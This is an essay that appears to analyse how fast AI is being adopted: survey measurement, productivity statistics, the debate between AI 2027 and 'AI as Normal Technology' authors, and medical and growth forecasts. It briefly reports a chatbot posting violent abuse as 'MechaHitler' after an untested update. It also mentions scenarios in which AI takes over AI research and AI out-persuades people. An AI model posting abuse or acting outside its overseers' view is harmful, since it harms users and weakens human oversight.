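Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. One reason is that some surveys count firms and others count people. In a town with nine ten-person shops and a hospital that employs 910, if only the hospital uses AI, 10% of employers use it, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, a second-hand account of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

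Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts Census results up to October 2026, when 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. This helps to explain why nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents reported regular use in their organisations. Among respondents whose organisations' revenue McKinsey reports, more than a third worked for organisations with revenue of over $1 billion a year. Such surveys measure the share of respondents, not the share of organisations. Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but its page wrongly describes this as 49% of organisations.

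Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17 or 18%. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write advertisements could honestly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Nobody knows yet how that will affect the answers.

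Results also depend on the period a survey asks about. Gallup's 53% includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year, whom a question about the past two weeks would usually miss. Executives may not know that their staff use personal accounts, and employees may not notice AI built into other software. Studies involving the same pollster also differ. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study run with Gallup in which 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. In Gallup's own tracking, 32% use it a few times a week, a higher share even though "at least weekly" is easier to meet.

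The surveys agree much better on growth than on levels, and growth matters more for comparing use with capability. The share of frequent users in Gallup's survey rose by 39% in a year, and the share of businesses using AI in the Census survey rose by 42% in eleven months. Short-term movements are less reliable. A chart of Census data widely shared in September 2025 showed large firms' reported use slipping from about 14% to 12%, which seemed to suggest they were giving up on AI. Under the survey's new wording, their reported use rose steadily from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

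### The computer and the internet at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, first circulated in 2024, is the best-known comparison with earlier technologies. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American adults under 65 that August, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, and found that about 39% had used generative AI. About 20% of Americans used personal computers three years after IBM's first model went on sale in 1981, and about the same share used the internet two years after it fully opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

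People tried generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and this result doesn't depend much on the starting dates. If we date the computer from the Apple II in 1977 and generative AI from OpenAI's release of GPT-3 to developers in 2020, AI took four years to reach 39% and the computer took seven to reach 20%. But AI had the great advantage that almost everyone already owned a device that could run it, much as 4G networks benefited from existing masts and phones.

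At work, the difference was much smaller. About 28% of employees used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, and about 25% used computers in 1984. The older survey also counted terminals connected to mainframes, so the share using personal computers would have been lower.

In the essay behind Narayanan's talk, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the comparison ignored how many hours people used each technology, and that a personal computer cost much more than a free chatbot. Most people used generative AI so seldom in 2024 that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. By this argument, counting users overstates AI's spread because trying it required so little commitment.

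This objection is largely right, but the hours have been rising. Bick and his co-authors later estimated that the share of American working time spent using generative AI grew from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. Hours can't be compared directly with those for computers, because the surveys of the 1980s asked whether people used a computer at work, not for how long. But employers who had paid thousands of dollars for a computer presumably expected workers to use it for more than a few minutes a day. AI has therefore probably gained users faster than the computer did but been used for fewer hours at the same age, at least until 2025.

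### Where people use AI heavily

Revenue is better evidence of serious use than the number of users, because customers seldom keep paying for something they have only tried. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter" (November 2026). Growth from the previous quarter had slowed to 47%, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output.

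Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking business from competitors, and a small number of heavy users can account for a lot of revenue. At the third-quarter rate, the company's annual revenue would be about $68 billion, or around 0.2% of American GDP, and some of that would come from customers abroad. A business that small relative to the economy can grow very fast without affecting national productivity much.

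Organisations use AI most deeply in software development. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents, and 31% of those at large organisations, say that their organisations are scaling coding agents, which write and change programs with little supervision. Nearly a third of respondents say that their organisation has decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with these tools. The tools are therefore changing how firms operate, as well as helping programmers to write code faster. In Gallup's August survey, 44% of employees in the technology sector used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and between 8 and 17% in most other industries.

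Programmers have several of the advantages that helped X-rays and ether to spread. They can often test within minutes whether the code works, they already have the equipment, and they can keep using most of their existing methods. But the workplace consultant Brian Elliott told Peck that AI has made writing code faster without speeding up decisions about what to do with it. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a new feature and AI halves that coding time, the feature arrives only 15% sooner.

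### Are productivity gains missing?

American productivity, measured as output per hour, rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. But much of that faster growth came before ChatGPT was released, and Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly has earlier causes and AI's effect has so far been small. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour.

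A new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever does anything useful with it. Soto and colleagues estimate that software, data centres and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to American growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports of equipment offset much of this in some quarters. Faster growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that firms are getting more out of AI.

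Most people use AI so little that a large effect on productivity would be surprising. In a survey by Bick and his co-authors in late 2024, users said that AI saved them 5.4% of their working hours. If the 32% of employees who now use it frequently all save that much, the total saving is 1.7% of all working hours. Spread over the period since ChatGPT's release, this would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and only if people spend all the saved time on equally productive work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some data rest on that assumption. If half of the saved time goes into longer breaks or unnecessary documents, the gain is half as large.

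An effect of that size is very hard to see in national figures. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the Bureau's first estimate of annualised growth for that quarter, and a month later the Bureau revised it from 3.6% to 4.9%. That revision was about three times the annual effect in the calculation above. There may be no missing gains to explain, in which case the statistics are consistent with light use.

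Some economists and business writers instead see the start of a J-curve, with firms making investments that the statistics don't record. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that the gains will appear in five to eight years, though he founded an AI company and has an interest in that view. He cites a Census Bureau working paper that found a J-curve among early adopters of industrial AI. But a large J-curve requires a lot of unrecorded investment, and most organisations haven't redesigned their work. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" and find that most adopters rent what they need from AI providers rather than building up their own capital. Firms that rent a model still need to retrain staff, but they have less to build. The J-curve is more plausible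 for the minority of firms that are reorganising than for the economy as a whole.

It is also possible that AI does little for a firm's output, even when it saves individuals time. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments usually measure a single task, and delays elsewhere can cancel the gain. They grouped American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but the differences between the groups had been fairly steady over time, and a strong effect from AI should have widened them.

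Poor measurement could be hiding some of the gains. If an agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages and charges half as much for each, its output doubles but its sales per employee don't change. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about sales per employee, so the head of this agency would correctly report no effect. Peck quotes Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. The same objection applies to Slok's calculation, because his evidence is flat revenue per worker and flat profit margins, and competition can keep both flat while customers benefit.

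Executives in the four-country survey expect larger effects soon. They predict that AI will raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them predict 2.25%. Managers have overestimated AI's effects before, at least on jobs. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had.

Following the same firms for several years would do more to separate these explanations than another national survey. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganise should first fall behind similar firms and later overtake them, and they should have records of staff time used for training and redesign. If AI's effects are small, heavy users should do no better than light users even after several years. If the problem is mismeasurement, physical counts such as pages translated, insurance claims settled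 or patients seen should rise even though revenue per worker stays flat.

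## Could AI itself remove the delay?

Past delays would be a poor guide to AI if AI could do much of the work of adopting a technology. In the models of diffusion, when knowledge grows faster, use keeps pace only if adoption speeds up by about as much. AI's success in research doesn't show that adoption will speed up that much. For example, a system that can prove theorems may be little help to a hospital whose nurses don't want to change their shifts.

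### Why AI might be an exception

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from mid-2025, makes the best-known case that AI will spread unusually fast. The project also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. With some steps that other writers have added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier machines did particular jobs, so people had to rearrange their work around them. A general system that takes instructions in ordinary language can fit into work as it is, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.
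2. Any rearranging that remains is itself skilled work, such as connecting software, redesigning procedures, training staff and filling in forms for regulators. A capable enough system can do that work too.
3. Each improvement in AI therefore speeds up adoption, both of AI and of other technologies.
4. Organisations that adopt boldly gain an advantage, so cautious ones have to follow or lose out.
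5. The largest effects don't depend on everyone. Only AI companies, governments and armed forces need to adopt quickly.
6. AI companies can use their systems to build better ones, until the systems can get around whatever obstacles are left.

The project's main evidence that AI needs little integration comes from the professions. Older hospital software, such as tools for predicting sepsis, required long meetings, large payments, technical staff and training sessions, but doctors could start using chatbots by typing a question. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use bypassed employers, and some broke their rules.

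The project also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance. In April 2025 several news outlets reported that a chatbot might have supplied the formula behind new American tariffs. The government denied this, but if it was true, a single session with a chatbot affected world trade.

AI could shorten the delay by doing much of the work of adoption itself. Suppose that connecting an AI system to an insurer's records takes 10,000 hours of work, and the insurer has five engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year. The job would take them a year. If AI agents did nine tenths of it, the engineers could finish the rest in about five weeks. But if the insurer's lawyers need six months to decide who may see the records, having agents do the engineering would not shorten those six months.

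### Separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to have that effect. In their account, each stage between research and economic effects has its own speed limit. Methods can improve quickly, but developers then have to turn them into products that work outside the laboratory, users have to learn when to rely on them, and organisations and laws have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

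Many AI products stall because they are capable but not reliable enough. An AI agent may be able to do every step in booking a trip and still fail often. If a job has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes only 36% of jobs without an error. To complete 99% of them, it needs to get each step right 99.95% of the time, unless it can catch its own mistakes.

That gap takes longest to close where errors do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to test each improvement on real roads before they could safely attempt the next. Tests can also mislead. A sepsis tool from the software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed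 antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is tacit and that privacy often prevents it from sharing the rest. Developers may therefore have to repeat the slow learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. If people can learn from so little experience, future AI may too, and the need for decades of trial and error would be a limitation of current methods only. This is a good answer to the claim that learning must be slow, but a weaker one where the information doesn't exist yet. For example, a system can't find out how many patients survive for five years until five years have passed, however efficiently it learns.

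In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AI mostly speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while the bottlenecks are often regulations or institutions. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages are obvious. In law, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce twice as many documents, neither is better off and the judge has more to read.

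The guide also disputes the evidence about doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide adds that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

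That last example partly supports the other side. The guide reports that use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Many people had evidently not known which model to pick, or hadn't bothered, and the software change solved the problem without requiring them to learn anything.

The two sides also disagree about whether much more capable AI could overcome political and organisational resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Ben Wilson's "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. This is consistent with their prediction about forecasting, though the professionals had been far ahead in spring 2025.

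"AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. But officials can usually approve a permit or change a rule without acting against their own interests, so ordinary persuasion might be enough.

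### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do nearly everything those humans do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, and that AI will not be a normal technology if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

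Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI could not be built in a laboratory alone, because it would require feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027*, by contrast, expects rapid progress once AI automates AI research. Its authors' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035.

Both sides predict a gradual start, so slow adoption so far doesn't favour either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point against Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that the dispute may last until people can watch far more capable systems face real obstacles.

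Strong AGI, as defined, would not necessarily remove every delay. It would match the best human engineers at everything, but even they have to wait for concrete to set and for planning permission.

### Do the boldest users set the pace?

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. In July 2025, for example, the chatbot on the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse after an untested update. Its owner briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it returned.

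Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the American industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive and remains in business, though it faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that carelessness caused the failures, but four companies are too few to establish this.

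Uber had more success ignoring taxi laws in its main business, which *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the debate, mentions as a model of how bold adopters of AI might outcompete firms that follow the rules. This is probably because officials found it hard to ban a taxi service that passengers liked, but easy to withdraw a permit from cars that looked dangerous. Bold users are therefore most likely to determine how fast AI is adopted where mistakes do little harm or are hard to trace, as is often the case when someone asks a chatbot a question.

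Competition could also spread a technology even if cautious firms don't change. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) reports an argument by the trading firm Citadel Securities that self-improving technology doesn't produce self-accelerating adoption, because people and institutions remain slow. The title also refers to a possible way around this, "Schumpeterian displacement", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which new firms replace old ones that can't adapt.

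Replacing old firms takes time as well. Suppose that new firms built around AI have 1% of a market, and that their sales grow by 50% a year relative to those of the old firms. They will need about eleven years to reach half of the market, or between six and seven if their relative sales double every year. And a start-up can't easily replace a court or a public hospital, even a slow one.

### The few who might be enough

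AI companies are among the organisations most likely to use new technology almost as soon as they know how to make it, because they face little regulation of how they work, their staff are experts, and they can test code quickly. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

It is much harder to establish how much this speeds up their research. Sarma and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from researchers at the companies, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, and that the most informative records are private. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust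 people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work.

Sarma and colleagues also warn that automating more of the research may not speed up progress, because the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. Chip makers have needed more and more research to keep progress steady, and AI research could have a similar problem. Experiments also need chips and electricity, which companies can't copy like software.

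Even very fast research inside AI companies would not by itself speed up the use of new technology elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues consider it a real possibility that laboratories could progress rapidly while use outside them remains slow. Some people find this possibility especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what was happening.

The evidence about governments is more limited. The AI Futures Project cites a survey from around 2025 in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But employees can use AI that often, for example to draft letters, without changing how their agency makes decisions.

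On military use, the project cites the US Defense Department's contracts in July 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, worth $800 million in total. *AI 2027* had forecast such contracts for late 2026. They show an intention to use AI, though the sum is only about a thousandth of the department's yearly budget. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their case for slow adoption doesn't cover military use. The atomic bomb shows how quickly a government can put a discovery to use when it thinks a war depends on it.

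### Like electricity, or like a new colleague?

Much of the disagreement comes from what people compare AI with. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress compares it with earlier technologies. Someone who saw Newcomen's steam engine might have predicted, correctly, that engines would replace horses, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. In 2024 Crawford guessed that the transition to AI would take decades. One of his readers pointed out that even a transition that slow would be over by the time a newborn child had finished graduate school.

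Another reader thought he had chosen the wrong comparison. This reader argued that AI as capable as an educated and enterprising immigrant should find useful work in years, months or even weeks, because such immigrants work out for themselves where they can be useful. The reader added that such AI did not yet exist and would probably need a new type of learning algorithm. Someone else objected that an immigrant may find odd jobs quickly but will seldom be running an important desk at an investment bank within a few months.

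In a further reply, a reader distinguished between helping workers and replacing them. An artist may take years to master new software, but a client can stop hiring artists immediately. The reader had planned to commission decorative capital letters for a website, but dropped the plan as soon as image models were good enough to make them.

That client could judge the pictures at a glance and needed nobody's permission, so the case resembles ether more than electric motors. Many jobs are harder to enter, even for humans. A foreign surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to pass American exams and repeat years of hospital training. Employers also know how to supervise, insure and dismiss people, but they are still working out how to do the equivalent with AI.

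Unlike a surgeon, an AI system can work in a thousand hospitals the day after it qualifies. AI could therefore spread much faster than any group of skilled immigrants. But every copy would have the same faults, so a regulator has good reason to examine the first one more carefully than it would a person.

How long AI will take depends on which causes of delay remain, so neither comparison settles it. Considering those causes separately is more useful.

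### Which causes of delay can AI shorten?

Lack of *information* is the cause of delay that AI can most easily reduce. A farmer or doctor can ask an AI which new findings apply to a particular field or patient and get an answer in seconds. However, many of the farmers Griliches studied already knew about hybrid corn and were waiting for seed that suited their land. Lack of information probably explains only a small part of the delay in rich countries today.

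AI should also make up for missing *skills*, by teaching people or by doing the task for them. Nelson and Phelps's less educated farmer, who waited for his friends to try an innovation first, could now get help in judging it. But users still need to know when to trust the help. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Better models can do more tasks, but users still have to recognise the tasks the models can't do. AI also helps less with manual skills.

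*Reorganisation* is harder. AI can map how a firm works and draft a better plan, but managers and staff have to agree on who gives up which tasks. The best recent evidence comes from Britain, where *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared how firms were managed in 2020 with the technologies they used in 2023. It scored each firm on practices such as setting targets, tracking performance and promoting on merit. Among firms that considered AI applicable to their business, those with higher scores were more likely to use it three years later, after allowing for size, industry, age, region and productivity.

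The same scores were less strongly linked to the use of cloud computing, and not linked to the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Tracking performance seemed to matter most. Firms with several sites were also more likely to use AI if individual sites could decide to introduce new products, perhaps because the people closest to the work can see where AI would help.

The effect was moderate. Estimates in *More than Just Plug & Play*, a September 2026 slide deck on the same research, imply a gain of four to five percentage points for a firm whose score was one standard deviation higher. About a third of firms in the sample used AI. The main analysis covers only 1,292 firms, and the survey ended in March 2024, when generative AI was new to most of them. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that good management may matter more for AI while it is still an emerging technology.

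But if AI needed almost no integration, management should have made little difference. The survey counted a firm as a user only if AI was part of its "processes or methods", so it would often have missed a doctor or lawyer who consulted a chatbot privately. So the AI Futures Project may be right that individuals need little help to start using AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that organisations need more.

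Other studies of organisations are consistent with this. MIT Sloan (2026) describes a healthcare organisation with 141 AI tools in use, and found that the main difference between success and failure was support for staff who experimented with AI, rather than technical capability. American multinationals got twice the productivity return from earlier information technology that domestic firms in the same industries and countries did, and research described by IESE attributes this to management practices. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as John Deere and works directly with farmers, much as the Detroit Edison Company helped factories to electrify. It would have little reason to do so if integration were trivial.

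The need for *physical equipment* varies most between uses. A translator needs only a computer to use AI, but a factory may need robots and a new layout. AI can help design these and plan the work, yet somebody still has to make and install the parts. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, though it expects AI's technical and bureaucratic help to overcome them.

*Regulation* covers several kinds of delay. AI could take a day to write an application that now takes months, and regulators could use AI to read it. AI can't shorten the time needed to observe a drug's long-term effects, although companies can overlap some stages of testing, as they did with the Covid-19 vaccines. Other delays are political choices. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people, even if that restriction slows progress. *Lab vs. Life*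 concludes that their forecast depends partly on people choosing to keep humans in charge and maintain safety measures even when they are strongly tempted not to.

*Trust* may be slow to build even when AI works well. According to Fortune (2025), many AI projects stall because nobody has settled who is accountable and individual users have to manage the errors. Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, which made the writing faster, but experts still had to vouch for it. People directed the work, checked the facts and reviewed the results, and the text went through many versions.

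It takes many cases to establish a good record. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious error less than once in 10,000 cases, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases in a row without a serious error. A clinic that sees 30 patients a day would need 1,000 days to collect that many, while a thousand such clinics could do it in one day by pooling their results, which is an advantage of software that many people use at once. But somebody has to check the cases, and some errors take years to show. Developers also replace their models every few months, and faster progress can make this more frequent, so by the time users have good evidence about one model, they may be using another.

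These causes often act one after another, which limits how much AI can shorten the total delay. Suppose that a new treatment takes ten years to reach most hospitals, with six years going on information, skills and reorganisation and four on equipment, approval and trust. If AI makes the first group of steps ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the delay falls to 4.6 years. That is less than half the original, but to keep up with a fivefold rise in the growth of knowledge, the delay would have to fall to two years. A fivefold cut is possible only if the steps that AI can't shorten make up less than a fifth of the original delay. That is probably true of much software work, where the product needs no new equipment or official approval and users can often test it at once, but almost certainly not of most medicine and heavy industry.

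## Which hopeful arguments about AI need quick use?

Many people expect the most from AI in medicine and heavy industry, where it can probably do least to shorten the delay between new knowledge and its use. Three especially influential hopes are that AI will bring a century of medical progress in a decade, that it will make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and that the country with the best AI will lead that economy. All three depend on new technology coming into use quickly, but a long delay would weaken each in a different way.

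### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, made the best-known argument about medicine in October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He takes for granted that such a system will exist fairly soon and asks what would happen in the next 5 to 10 years. Simplified, his argument has six steps:

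1. A small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology.
2. Talent limits how often people make them, so AI could make them at least ten times as often.
3. Biologists could therefore make 50 to 100 years' worth of discoveries in 5 to 10 years.
4. Treatments that work very well can get through clinical trials in about a year. (This step uses the assumption.)
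5. Once a drug exists, doctors and patients generally use it. (This step uses it too.)
6. Within about a decade of such AI, people could therefore prevent or cure most diseases, and might live to 150.

Amodei defends the steps that use the assumption, but only for medicine. He accepts that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. He also accepts that experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time, that the necessary data may not exist, and that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, so he doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in a year. But he thinks AI would gradually find ways around many obstacles, for example by making laboratory models of disease so accurate that researchers need fewer trials on people.

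CRISPR is good evidence that talent is scarce. Biologists had known of it in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. More ingenuity could probably have shortened that delay, because the missing step was an idea.

Amodei is also right that better drugs need smaller trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The number needed falls from 256 when d is 0.25 to 16 when d is 1. But small trials are bad at finding side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 20, a group of 16 has a 44% chance of including no such case.

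His hope for longer lives relies on the assumption less openly. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so he considers it "on trend" for another century of progress to double it again. But much of the earlier gain came from applying what people already knew in 1900, such as the germ theory of disease and the value of clean water. Faster research would speed up the discovery of new knowledge, but not the work of putting it to use, which also took place throughout the century.

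### One drug's timetable

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how much of the total development time AI has saved so far. The disease scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to choose an enzyme to target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports the company's plan for the remaining steps.

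| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | end of 2019 | |
| Company chooses a molecule for development | about mid-2021 | 18 months |
| Results of a first trial in patients | June 2025 | 4 years |
| First patient in the Phase 3 trial | September 2026 | 15 months |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
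| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) | 3 months |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) | 6 months |

The whole process would take nearly 11 years, and the part that AI sped up took 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early discovery at two and a half to four years. By that estimate, AI saved one to two and a half years from a process that would otherwise have taken about 12 or 13. The company's chief executive told Proffitt that after this stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

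AI could speed up some of the rest. The company needs 320 patients from about 50 hospitals and clinics, and at the planned pace each site will find one patient every four months. Software that searches medical records might find patients sooner. If recruitment took 6 months instead of 26, approval could come in January 2029. But faster computers can't shorten the 52 weeks that each patient spends taking the drug or a placebo.

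The drug may also fail. The first trial in patients had only 71 people and 12 weeks of treatment. On average, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98 ml more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. According to AJMC, the 95% confidence intervals were 11 to 186 ml for the drug and −116 to 76 ml for the placebo, which overlap considerably.

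Even if regulators approve the drug, patients may be slow to get it. Sheffield, Cassel and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional patterns in diagnosis and antifibrotic-era treatment uptake for IPF and PPF*, studied the records of almost 60,000 Americans with the disease. Two drugs for it reached the US market after successful trials in 2014. The share of patients with a prescription for either drug rose from 2.6% in 2015 to 29.3% in 2024. If rentosertib followed the same path from 2030, fewer than a third of patients would have a prescription for it in 2040, twenty years after AI identified its target.

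Other data show much wider use. *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a study of patients in France, Germany, Japan and the United States, found that 57% were taking one of the two drugs in 2016 and 69% in 2019. Sheffield and colleagues note that estimates range from about 25% in insurance claims to 70% in patient registries, perhaps because registries include more patients who see specialists. In their own data, use in 2024 was 34% at academic hospitals and 20% elsewhere. The two drugs are also expensive, have unpleasant side effects and only slow the disease. A drug that clearly reversed the scarring would probably spread faster.

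Amodei's claim that people use the drugs they have is therefore more accurate for patients of well-informed specialists than for patients in general. Rentosertib shows why even a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery might not help many patients within ten years. It is only a partial test of his argument, because its makers used much weaker AI than he has in mind.

Suppose that powerful AI makes a century's worth of medical discoveries, spread evenly over ten years. If each discovery takes 5 years to reach most patients, all will be in wide use 15 years after the AI arrives. If each takes 15 years, all will be in wide use after 25 years, and if each takes 30, after 40. At the normal pace of research, the same discoveries would all be in wide use after 105, 115 or 130 years, so AI brings the last of them forward by 90 years in every case. Most of the long-run benefit to humanity remains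 despite the delay, but the delay matters a great deal to people alive today. Someone who was 50 when the AI arrived would be 65, 75 or 90 by the time all the treatments were in wide use.

Amodei is less confident about poor countries. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but stresses that this would take a huge effort. The slow arrival of Covid-19 vaccines in low-income countries is a discouraging precedent. He mentions mobile phones, which are a more encouraging precedent, but people could buy phones without a clinic or a nurse.

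### Growth that feeds on itself

Some economists think AI could make the whole world economy grow about ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year and consider it about as likely as not that AI will cause it this century. Tom Davidson used the same threshold in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. By their account, he put the chance at 30% this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. The argument is roughly this:

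1. AI becomes able to do nearly all the work that people do, including research.
2. Investors can pay for more AI workers, whereas they can't quickly increase the number of people.
3. AI workers, and the technologies they invent, add to output as soon as they exist. (This step uses the assumption.)
4. The extra output pays for more AI workers and more research, so growth keeps feeding on itself.

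Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a simple model in which output is Y = A·K^β, where K is capital, including AI workers, and A is productivity. Research raises A with diminishing returns. Using estimates from Bloom and colleagues, they calculate that doubling research spending eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If β is 0.9, doubling both capital and research multiplies output by 2^1.22, or about 2.3. Because output more than doubles, it can pay for more than twice as much investment, and each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. Growth accelerates in this way for any β above 0.68.

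As in Romer's model, A represents both what researchers know and what production uses. The figure of 0.32 is estimated from actual productivity, so it reflects how well the economy has absorbed new ideas at the usual pace. But it is weak evidence about whether the economy could absorb them ten times as fast.

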